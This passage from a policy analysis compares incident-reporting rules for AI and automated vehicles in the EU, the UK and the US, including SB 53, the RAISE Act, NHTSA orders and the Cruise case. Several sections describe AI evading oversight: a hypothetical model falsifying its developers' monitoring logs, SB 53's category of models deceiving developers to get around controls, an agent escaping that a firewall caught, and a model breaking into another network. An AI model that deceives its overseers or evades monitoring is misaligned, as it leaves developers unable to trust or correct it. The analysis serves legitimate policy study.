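The Act gives much stronger protection to companies in a regulatory sandbox, a program in which they develop and test an AI system under an authority's supervision. Under Article 57(12), which activeMind.legal reproduces, the authorities may not fine a participant for violating the Act if it observes the agreed plan and conditions and follows their guidance in good faith. If authorities responsible for other laws helped supervise the system and gave guidance, the Act also bars fines under those laws. Participants remain liable for any damage they cause to others.

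Within these limits, the protection from fines resembles transactional immunity, but it depends on whether the company followed the agreed plan, not on whether it reported the failure. If the call-ranking software had failed during a supervised trial that the company ran according to the plan, the company would pay no fine, even if a journalist had exposed the failure. If the company had skipped a test the plan required, an immediate and candid report would not restore the protection.

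The sandbox also does not cover failures that occur after the company has left it and begun selling the software, as the death in the example did. Sandboxes are not yet widely available. The Omnibus gives member states until 2 August 2027 to have at least one running, and lets the AI Office set one up for the systems it supervises.

### The engineer who speaks up

Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to people who report violations of the Act, and has applied since 2 August 2026. Suppose an engineer learns that her manager released the call-ranking software without the accent test, and she tells the authority. Her employer may not dismiss or demote her for reporting it, as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true and used a channel that the directive recognizes.

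The directive protects her against retaliation, but the authority can still fine the company because of what she disclosed. It also may not help her if she was the one who skipped the test. It protects her from liability for the disclosure, but she remains responsible under ordinary law for earlier conduct that was not necessary to reveal the violation.

An employee is least protected if she says nothing and the company's own report names her as the person who skipped a test. She is then not a whistleblower, and the AI Act does not stop her employer from using the report to discipline her. The EU's aviation regulation would protect a mechanic in the same position.

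The Code of Practice includes a commitment for developers to promote a "healthy risk culture". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) compares this commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries. One of the Code's examples is not retaliating against workers who pass on information about systemic risks. This promise is useful, but it concerns people who speak up about a danger and does not specify how an employer will treat an engineer's own mistake.

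### "Not an admission of wrongdoing"

The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice contains a form of no-admission clause, a recital in which the developers that sign the Code recognize that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

These words have little legal force. The Code is voluntary, and the companies do the recognizing, not the Commission. The Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and notes that following one does not create a presumption that a company complies with the Act. A developer may still rely on a code to help show that it meets its obligations, if the Commission has assessed the code as adequate. But the recital imposes no obligations on the officials who read the developer's report.

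Even a binding version would change little, because the Commission could still quote what the developer wrote about removing the filter. The clause may help more with journalists and investors, who might otherwise take the existence of a report as proof of guilt.

In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance and a template for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) lists ensuring accountability among the aims of Article 73, alongside detecting risks early, which suggests the Commission does not see the reports only as a way to learn. The consultation draft (European Commission, 2025) does not cover reports on general-purpose models. In October 2025 lawyers expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *European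 Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025).

A limit on using reports against the companies that file them would be more reliable in the Act itself than in Commission guidance. The Commission has to follow its own guidelines or justify departing from them, but the EU's highest court has held in competition law that Commission notices do not bind national authorities. National authorities will receive most reports under Article 73.

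### Britain's inspectors of self-driving vehicles

The United Kingdom has taken a different approach to self-driving vehicles. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for government inspectors who investigate incidents to understand and reduce the risks, not to establish blame or liability. Britain's air accident investigators work on the same principle.

Suppose a self-driving taxi hits a cyclist because its software mistook her for a road sign. An inspector can explain the error and recommend a correction without deciding whether the company was at fault. The company may find it easier to be frank with this inspector than with an official who will also set its fine. But limiting the inspector's purpose does not give the company immunity. The police can still investigate the collision, and the regulator can use its own powers to obtain the taxi's data and penalize the company.

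The Act lets the regulator require companies to collect and share safety information and to answer its questions. A company commits a crime if it gives false information or withholds information relevant to safety, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The company must also nominate a manager who answers for the information and can be personally liable. Britain therefore assigns learning from incidents to an inspector and punishment to the regulator, but the company's compulsory disclosures still go to the regulator.

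The British government is bringing the Act into force in stages, and in 2025 it planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. It is too early to tell whether companies will be more candid with an inspector who cannot fine them, even though they know the regulator can demand much of the same information.

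## Do American AI and automated-vehicle rules limit how incident reports may be used?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal order on crashes of automated vehicles all require companies to report certain failures. None of them stops the authorities from using a report to penalize the company that filed it. The two state laws penalize little besides bad reporting and broken commitments, so a report to either state exposes an AI company to smaller penalties than a report in Europe. The stated purpose of the federal order is to check whether companies are dealing with safety defects, and the regulator has opened investigations based on their reports.

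### Who must report to California

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, which come in four kinds:

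- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.
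- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

Only the last kind can occur without any harm, so it is the closest the law comes to requiring reports of near misses. It is also the kind outsiders are least likely to discover on their own.

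The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority can be the police, so in these cases the first account may go to people who investigate crimes.

The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer does not have to explain what caused the incident. If it learns more later, it may amend the report but is not required to.

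### What California can punish

Suppose a large developer promises in its published safety framework to test every new model for attempts to evade monitoring before its own engineers use it. A manager skips the test to meet a deadline. Two weeks later, the company finds that the model has been falsifying the logs that engineers use to check its work. Nobody is hurt, but assume the deception is serious enough to count as a critical safety incident.

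The deception is not itself a violation of SB 53. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer on only four grounds:

- It failed to publish or send a document that the law requires.
- It made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.
- It failed to report an incident.
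- It failed to comply with its own framework.

Under the last ground, a company can be penalized for the conduct behind an incident. SB 53 required this particular test only because the company had promised it, so skipping it was a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million depending on severity. Hiding the incident would be a separate violation, with its own penalty of up to $1 million. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

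Because the law ties penalties to a company's own promises, an incident report would give the state less to punish if those promises were vaguer. A framework that commits the company to "appropriate testing," for example, is harder to break than one that names a test and a deadline. The law requires frameworks to cover ten subjects, including cybersecurity and incident response, but it gives developers considerable freedom over how specific their commitments are.

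No clause bars the attorney general from using the company's report as evidence or as a lead. The Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Before doing so, it must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but it need not consider whether the recipient might use the report to punish the company. The company also cannot invoke the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, because that privilege does not cover corporations.

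SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so journalists and competitors cannot demand them under that law. The exemption keeps reports confidential but does not restrict how they may be used. It does not bind the attorney general, and the Act does not specify whether a court could order the company to give its own copy to an injured person's lawyers. The Act also preserves rights and remedies under other laws, so a report could matter in a lawsuit or prosecution unrelated to the framework.

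The two maximum penalties are $1 million each, the same as in the earlier example of a violation and the failure to report it. If the state had a 5 percent chance of discovering the falsified logs on its own, staying silent would cost the company $100,000 on average. Reporting would cost less only if it led to a penalty for the skipped test less than 10 percent of the time.

That is possible because the company can report the falsified logs without mentioning the test, as long as it does not mislead anyone about whether it followed its framework. SB 53 makes reporting less risky mainly by requiring few details, so the state may never learn why the incident happened. For a company this size, though, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and bad publicity would probably worry it more than either penalty.

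Under SB 53, smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents as large ones, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. A start-up that trained a big enough model and hid an incident would therefore break the law without owing a penalty under it. For such a company, the duty to report works much like a voluntary program, and it gets no protection under the law in return for reporting.

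Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The office must limit access to the summaries to people with a specific need to know. The clause that lets the office pass on incident reports does not mention these summaries, so a developer could argue that the office should not pass them on. Even if that argument succeeded, the attorney general could still ask the developer for the same information.

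Under SB 53, California may designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute for its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict, even if it does not require that California receive a copy of the reports. If Congress restricted how reports to a federal agency could be used, as it did for cyberattack reports in CIRCIA, a developer that chose to report under the federal rule could gain protection that SB 53 does not offer. Failing to meet the federal standard would still violate SB 53.

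As of early December 2026, no enforcement case based on an SB 53 incident report appears to be public. Outsiders also know little about how many reports California has received, because the state's first annual summary is not due until January 2027. That summary will contain only anonymized totals and similar information, so it may not show whether any report led to an investigation.

### New York's version

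New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. The governor signed the final version, which replaced one passed in 2025, on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same four kinds of critical safety incident as SB 53 and makes the same four kinds of conduct punishable.

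| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | All frontier developers | All frontier developers whose models have a link to New York |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Deadline for imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
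| Who receives the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who may seek penalties for failing to report | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The New York deadline makes it harder to put off a report by leaving an internal investigation unfinished. If engineers at the developer with the falsified logs already had good reason to think the model had deceived the company, the company could not wait for a committee to decide that formally.

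New York's law also ties reports more directly to enforcement. The new office must consider sending them to the attorney general "as appropriate", whereas California only allows its emergency office to pass them on. New York's office may share summaries of internal risk assessments as well as incident reports, and it may send both to "other governmental entities", a phrase that does not exclude officials in other states. California's attorney general could therefore receive from New York a summary that California's emergency office had not shared.

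New York's reports may also become more revealing than California's. The initial form requires the same few facts, but the office may adopt rules requiring further information after an incident. If it asked the developer to explain why the model had been able to falsify the logs, the developer would have to mention the skipped test to answer honestly. The Act does not bar the attorney general from using that answer. The office could try to adopt rules limiting its own use of reports, but nothing in the Act clearly lets it bind the attorney general.

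Two clauses of the Act may look more protective than they are. One says that the Act does not give private people a right to sue over violations, but it does not block lawsuits under other laws. The other lets a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm, for instance a customer who had disabled a safeguard. The developer's own report could still be used as evidence against that argument.

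New York, too, may accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own, but a developer that follows the federal rule instead must send the state a copy of each report. That could weaken a federal restriction on how reports are used. The bar in CIRCIA, for example, would not cover a copy that New York received directly from the developer.

### The employees the laws protect

SB 53 protects "covered employees", the people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If an engineer on the team that monitors the model learns that her manager skipped the test, the company may not retaliate against her for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. This protection applies only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company violated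 the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

A covered employee who sues has to show only that her disclosure contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it.

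The law protects the engineer for taking evidence directly to the attorney general, the only official who can seek penalties under the Act, but it does not shield the company. It makes the state more likely to discover a violation that the company hasn't reported. Staying silent is therefore riskier for the company, though the consequences of reporting are unchanged.

SB 53 also gives little help to the person who made the mistake. If a manager confesses to the attorney general that he skipped a test, the company may not punish him for confessing, but it can try to prove that it would have disciplined him for skipping the test anyway. If he says nothing and the company's own report blames him, he has no protection, which is also true under the EU's AI Act. Employees outside the risk teams must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

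The RAISE Act contains no protection against retaliation. Earlier drafts did, but the final version dropped it along with independent audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York's general labour law protects employees who disclose violations of law or substantial and specific dangers to public safety. It would probably cover the engineer, but she would not have the anonymous channel or the monthly updates.

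### Crash reports that lead to investigations

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, has required reports of automated-vehicle crashes since 2021. NHTSA says that before then, its sources of prompt crash information were limited and varied by manufacturer. The current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

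The order applies to the manufacturers and operators named in an attached list. It covers both self-driving systems and partial systems that steer and control speed while a human driver stays responsible. A company must report a crash if its system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of it. The company has five days if:

- someone died or went to hospital;
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
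- an airbag deployed;
- a vehicle needed towing, if the crash involved a self-driving system.

Less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles go into monthly reports. Reporting deadlines start when the company receives notice of a crash, and even an unverified news story counts as notice. A company therefore cannot avoid the duty to report by declining to check whether the story is true.

NHTSA's order describes the reports as a way to enforce the law. The agency uses them to evaluate whether companies are meeting their duties to keep vehicles free of safety defects and to recall vehicles if defects appear. It also intends to publish most of the information in them. A company may ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the system, whether the vehicle was operating under the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

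A self-driving taxi can hit someone without its manufacturer violating federal vehicle safety law. The manufacturer violates the law if the crash reveals a defect and it fails to recall the vehicles in time. Its own reports can then be used against it, because they can help NHTSA find the defect and later help establish when the manufacturer knew about it. By contrast, an airline that disclosed a comparable violation to the FAA could avoid a fine by correcting it.

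A crash report can quickly lead to an investigation. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), Waymo's own crash report prompted the investigation that the agency opened on 28 January 2026, after one of the company's robotaxis injured a child. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. In a larger case, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), NHTSA relied on crash reports, drivers' complaints and news stories. That investigation covers about 2.9 million Teslas and concerns violations such as driving through red lights.

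Investigations and recalls are not punishments, so a restriction on using reports to punish would matter only if NHTSA later sought a fine, for example because the manufacturer had delayed a recall.

The order does not cover every danger, because it requires reports only of crashes. NHTSA learned from the press that Waymo vehicles had driven past stopped school buses without hitting anyone, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo issued a recall, but NHTSA then opened another inquiry because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date of the remedy. The order also does not reward companies for volunteering reports of such near misses.

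A late, incomplete or untruthful report is itself punishable, and can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it was investigating numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes they described.

### What Cruise left out

The best-known American penalties over an automated-vehicle report concern Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped.

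The car's software then made a second mistake, classifying the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over as it would after a minor collision. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles an hour before stopping again with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), then in force, required Cruise to send a report within a day and an update within ten days. In both, Cruise accurately said that a human driver had knocked a pedestrian in front of a robotaxi, which had braked but could not avoid her. Cruise employees knew by the next morning that the robotaxi had then dragged her, but both documents left out the dragging, the part of the event that Cruise's engineers most needed to fix.

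Cruise also met regulators and tried to show them video of the crash. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that Cruise's staff had meant to show the video without explaining it. Connection problems interrupted some showings, and nobody pointed out the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

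On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers. The main reasons it gave were that the cars were not safe enough for public roads and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled the software in 950 cars.

The fines came the following year:

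| Authority | Date | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Leaving the dragging out of the required reports |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 | Submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation |

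The last was a criminal fine. Cruise admitted the offence, and prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if the company kept to a three-year agreement. NHTSA also required Cruise to improve its compliance and give the agency more information about its operations.

All three fines, more than $2.1 million in total, punished Cruise for what it failed to tell the authorities, not for hitting or dragging the woman. The permit suspension was partly a response to how the car drove, but taking an unsafe vehicle off the road is remedial action.

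A use restriction would not normally have protected Cruise, because such rules cover the information a reporter discloses, and Cruise was in trouble for failing to disclose information. The American spill laws and the FAA's program for airline employees do not protect deliberately false reports. If they did, a company could send a misleading report and claim protection for having sent it.

The Cruise case is poor evidence that the company stayed silent because regulators could use its reports against it. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that wrongly blamed the robotaxi for starting the crash. Cruise also needed the state's permission to keep its robotaxis on the road. A promise not to fine Cruise over the crash would have addressed neither concern.

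### Bills before Congress

Congress has considered several bills on advanced AI in 2026. A June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required developers to report critical safety incidents. It defined these incidents more broadly than the states do and would have covered more near misses. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that an incident would not have had to cause actual harm, though the definition left out models that deceive their developers.

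The draft could also have overridden state laws on frontier developers, including the reporting rules in those laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Its main sponsors turned the part on frontier models into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. That version would have overridden new state laws on incident reporting, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor.

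The three leading federal AI proposals in early December were a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares their regulators, powers and liability rules, and mentions no limit on using a company's reports against it. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act could continue to apply.

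The bills would change what a company risks by reporting, even if Congress never debates limits on how reports may be used. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a report filed under it would reveal fewer violations of federal law. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The developer with the falsified logs might then worry less about a fine than about losing months of sales while officials decided whether to approve its next model.

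The SAFE AI Act would add the most legal risk for developers who report incidents. It would require models to meet government safety standards and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a model broke into another company's network, the developer's report could become that company's best evidence against the developer.

The same bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator working alongside the developer's engineers might notice falsified logs without waiting for a report, which would make hiding the falsification riskier. The evaluator could also supply independent evidence, so a ban on using the company's report might not prevent a penalty. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

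The table below covers the three sets of rules already adopted. An empty cell means the rule lacks that protection. The table leaves out exemptions from public records laws, which don't restrict how reports may be used.

| Rule | Person who reports or discloses | Use or action barred | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developer | | |
| SB 53 | Employee responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Retaliation by the developer for a protected disclosure | Action the developer proves it would have taken anyway for legitimate, independent reasons |
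| RAISE Act | Frontier developer | | |
| RAISE Act | Employee | | |
| Federal crash reporting order | Manufacturer or operator | | |
| Federal crash reporting order | Employee | | |

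## Should AI reporting laws limit punishment based on reports?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the American state laws stop officials from using an AI company's incident report to fine it. Many other governments have not yet written a reporting law, so they could limit this use of reports from the start. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious incidents, and recorded 78 gaps where it looked for such a provision.

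Whether governments should limit punishment depends partly on what they want the reports for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine American industries, including rail, nuclear power and healthcare. Wei and Heim found that few systems both help an industry learn from its failures and hold companies responsible for them, because learning requires candid reports and the prospect of a fine discourages them. They suggest that a government that wants both may need two systems.

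### Near misses that nobody else can see

Near misses provide the best argument for protection. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1 percent did major harm. If AI follows a similar pattern, a law that requires reports only of disasters will miss most of the warnings. But outsiders rarely see an AI near miss. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that AI has no widely adopted equivalent of the systems other dangerous industries use to detect near misses. If a model falsifies its developer's logs and an engineer catches it, outsiders will hear about it only if someone inside the company decides to tell them.

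A law can punish silence, but that threat is weak when the company is the only witness.

Wei and Heim report a consensus among researchers that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss, since it caused no harm. A better reason is that nobody else could have reported the event, and this reason still allows a law to exclude reckless conduct from protection. Protecting reporters because they caused no harm would also protect a developer that knowingly switched off a safeguard and avoided harm only because of a power cut.

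Uncertainty about what companies must report is another reason to limit punishment based on reports. Sidhu and colleagues show that official definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. They also ask when one incident ends and the next begins. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous medical advice to 1,000 people, its developer may have one incident to report or 1,000, which greatly affects the possible penalty where the law sets fines per violation.

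Some vagueness in the definition of a reportable incident is useful. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that incident reports can reveal dangers that regulators did not think to list in advance, and a narrow definition would lose that benefit. But if the definition is broad and officials can use a report as evidence against the filer, a cautious lawyer will advise against reporting anything that doesn't clearly qualify. A limit on punishment based on reports would make it safer to report such cases.

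Legislators could write clearer definitions instead. Wei and Heim write that American carmakers exploited unclear rules about which safety documents they had to hand over. The carmakers denied that defects existed or that the problems concerned safety, and one later recalled vehicles over the disputed issues. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have developers decide in advance which events count as incidents. This would help with failures that developers can foresee, but the most valuable reports may be about unforeseeable ones.

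The broadest argument for limits is that fear of penalties makes companies report fewer problems and look for fewer of them. Wei and Heim write that people and companies in other industries often give fear of liability as a reason for not reporting. They also cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they expect a lawsuit. For AI, missing records could be worse than a missing report, since an agent's logs may be the only account of what it did. A law can require a company to keep logs, but making the company search them for problems is much harder.

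There is little evidence for this. In one survey, 72 percent of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports, but doctors' stated intentions are a poor guide to what an AI company would do. The best evidence about companies in Wei and Heim's review suggests the opposite. A 2023 study by Kesari found that making companies report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1 percent, possibly because companies took more care. Reporting to an enforcer can therefore improve safety by itself. But thieves eventually use stolen data, so customers complain even if the company says nothing, whereas a near miss inside an AI company gives outsiders no such evidence.

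### What protection would cost

Opponents of protection also argue from the fact that outsiders cannot see inside AI companies. Justin Philip Flores, commenting on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, points out that air traffic controllers can watch an aircraft whether or not its pilot reports anything, whereas the public learned of recent AI failures only when the companies chose to disclose them. He thinks lawmakers would therefore find it hard to offer AI companies immunity. Even customers' complaints tend to reach companies first. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81 percent of the time and a government agency only 10 percent.

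A regulator gives up little by promising not to use a report against a developer that would otherwise have kept quiet, because without the report it might have had no evidence. But a developer that would have reported anyway, perhaps because too many employees knew about the problem, gets protection the public did not need to give.

Flores's examples suggest that outsiders notice more than he acknowledges. By his account, a cloud firewall caught one of Alibaba's agents escaping, and Hugging Face detected the OpenAI intrusion into its systems on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI disclosed it. Outsiders may notice when an agent breaks into someone else's system, but they probably won't notice when a model deceives only its own developer.

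Limits on using reports are harder to justify when someone has been harmed. Gabriel Accascina, the pilot and former UN official who wrote the CircleID article, asks whether secrecy about AI failures would protect the company whose system failed or the users still exposed to the fault. He would keep reports confidential but publish the lessons, which would help future users more than past victims. If an AI agent wiped a clinic's medication records and a patient died, the developer's report might be the family's best evidence.

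Legislators could apply the limit to regulators but not to courts hearing claims for damages, which EU aviation law leaves to national law. But a developer that feared a lawsuit more than a fine would still write a guarded report. It may be better to protect the report but not the logs behind it, and to require the developer to tell victims separately what happened. Victims could then prove their case without the report, though finding the right entry among millions in a log is much harder than reading an admission in a report.

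New regulators also have fewer other sources of evidence. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post by the Canary Institute, criticizes the FRONTIER Act for requiring incident reports without giving the officials who receive them any power to demand documents. As introduced, the bill created a new Under Secretary of Commerce to run the system and appropriated no money for it. Such an office could hardly build a case against a company without the company's own report. The post nevertheless praises aviation's immunity for prompt reports for keeping people from hiding mistakes.

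A new office also needs information more urgently than fines, since it is still learning what careful developers do. But it risks growing too close to the companies, as the FAA's inspector did at Southwest. Wei and Heim warn that copying the FAA's collaborative relationship with airlines could raise the same concern in AI.

Another objection is that immunity might bring in few extra reports, because the penalties in state law are modest and the largest developers would hardly notice them. But modest penalties also mean that states would give up little by granting immunity.

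Penalties may also grow. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would count each day of a violation separately, so a large developer that ignored its own safety framework for 90 days could owe up to $90 million. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and could sue for these penalties. The bill's section on reporting would not stop them from using the reports in those lawsuits.

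### How far aviation is a guide

Aviation's success with protected reporting has been hard to repeat, even in other forms of transport. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, but Wei and Heim note that only 23 of 800 companies took part, and that some withdrew because they thought the system ineffective. Wei and Heim are unsure whether aviation is a good model for AI. The answer depends on which features of aviation made protection work there.

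The most damaging difference between aviation and AI is that the FAA has many other ways to find violations. It has radar and inspectors, and it runs at least eight voluntary reporting programs for different groups of staff. One study estimated that its systems, which include one main source and at least ten smaller ones, capture 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. So the FAA can still act against a pilot whose report it is not allowed to read. AI regulators have few such sources, so a broad immunity could leave them unable to punish even serious violations. This weakens the case for adopting one before they have inspectors or reliable access to logs.

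The lack of independent investigators weakens the case too. After a crash, the NTSB establishes the cause without having to rely on the airline's account. It cannot penalize anyone, and companies take part partly to learn what it finds. AI has no equivalent. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists roughly 1,600 incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace* tentatively concludes that nobody with the power to ask follow-up questions has investigated any of them. The US government created a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 but dissolved it in January 2025, in the middle of an investigation.

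*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) calls for an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the paper, repeated the recommendation in a follow-up. Such an agency would make it less risky to protect companies' reports, because it could determine what caused a death without using the developer's account.

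Shared technical standards help people in aviation separate ordinary mistakes from reckless ones. An aircraft flying at 12,600 feet instead of 12,000 is clearly off its assigned altitude, and other pilots can judge how easy the mistake was to make. AI developers have not agreed on how much testing is enough, so it would be hard to apply a rule that excludes gross negligence from protection. This affects how protection should be designed more than whether it should exist. A law could begin with exclusions that need no agreed standard, such as lying in a report or knowingly breaking a published safety commitment.

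Airliners also fly the same approaches every day, so a warning about one runway can stay useful for years. AI developers often replace a model within months, and customers use the same model in very different ways, so a lesson from one report may soon be outdated or apply to few other cases. But copies of a model share its faults, so one report can prevent the same failure in thousands of workplaces within a week. These differences support protecting only reports filed quickly, but they don't justify withholding protection altogether.

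Regulators can suspend the personal licences of pilots and controllers, but AI engineers need no licence, and AI reporting laws mostly penalize companies. Much of the evidence from aviation concerns frightened individuals, such as the Danish controllers, so it only weakly supports immunity for AI companies. It better supports protecting engineers, but the main threat to an engineer is her employer, so the law would have to restrain employers. Engineers' willingness to speak up matters even in a company with good automatic monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

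Unions help run the FAA's program for airline staff, and Wei and Heim point out that the AI industry has virtually no unions. A statute can still give AI engineers the protection that pilots get through an agreement, and that protection would not lapse during a pay dispute, unlike several airlines' programs in 2008.

### A bill that would protect developers

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give AI companies unusually strong protection. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives in June. PYMNTS reported in *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) that he sees it as an early-warning mechanism and thinks a separate bill on reporting could pass more easily than a broad AI law.

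Under the bill, developers of models that could threaten national security or public safety would have seven days to report events such as the theft of a model's weights or a model's attempt to evade human oversight. The bill also covers near misses in which serious harm was likely and only luck or someone outside the company prevented it. That clause would not require a report if the developer's own safeguard stopped the harm.

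Nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case, or demand a copy for that purpose. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. The bill leaves three things possible:

- Agencies may use the information to respond to a danger or prevent one.
- The Commerce Department may use it to enforce the duty to report, with penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a violation.
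- The developer remains liable for the underlying conduct if information obtained independently of the report can establish that liability.

This comes close to derivative-use immunity. Like the FAA's 1976 circular, the bill does not settle whether evidence counts as independent if officials looked for it because of the report. Unlike the aviation rules, the bill has no exception for recklessness or wilful misconduct, so a developer that deliberately switched off a safeguard to save money could still keep its report out of court.

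The protection also covers only the developer. Prosecutors could use the report against an engineer it names, and her employer could dismiss her over it. EU aviation law, by contrast, clearly protects the individual but leaves the company's position uncertain.

Under the bill, the Commerce Department could penalize a developer that broke its reporting duty by lying. But the bill also bans the use of reports in criminal cases, with no clear exception for crimes under other laws, such as the false reporting that Cruise admitted. The Clean Water Act and the Superfund law both make an exception for false statements, and Congress could easily add one to this bill.

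The bill's limit on enforcement resembles the one in CIRCIA, the law on reporting cyberattacks, but CIRCIA is too new to show whether this kind of protection makes companies more candid.

### Other proposals and whom they protect

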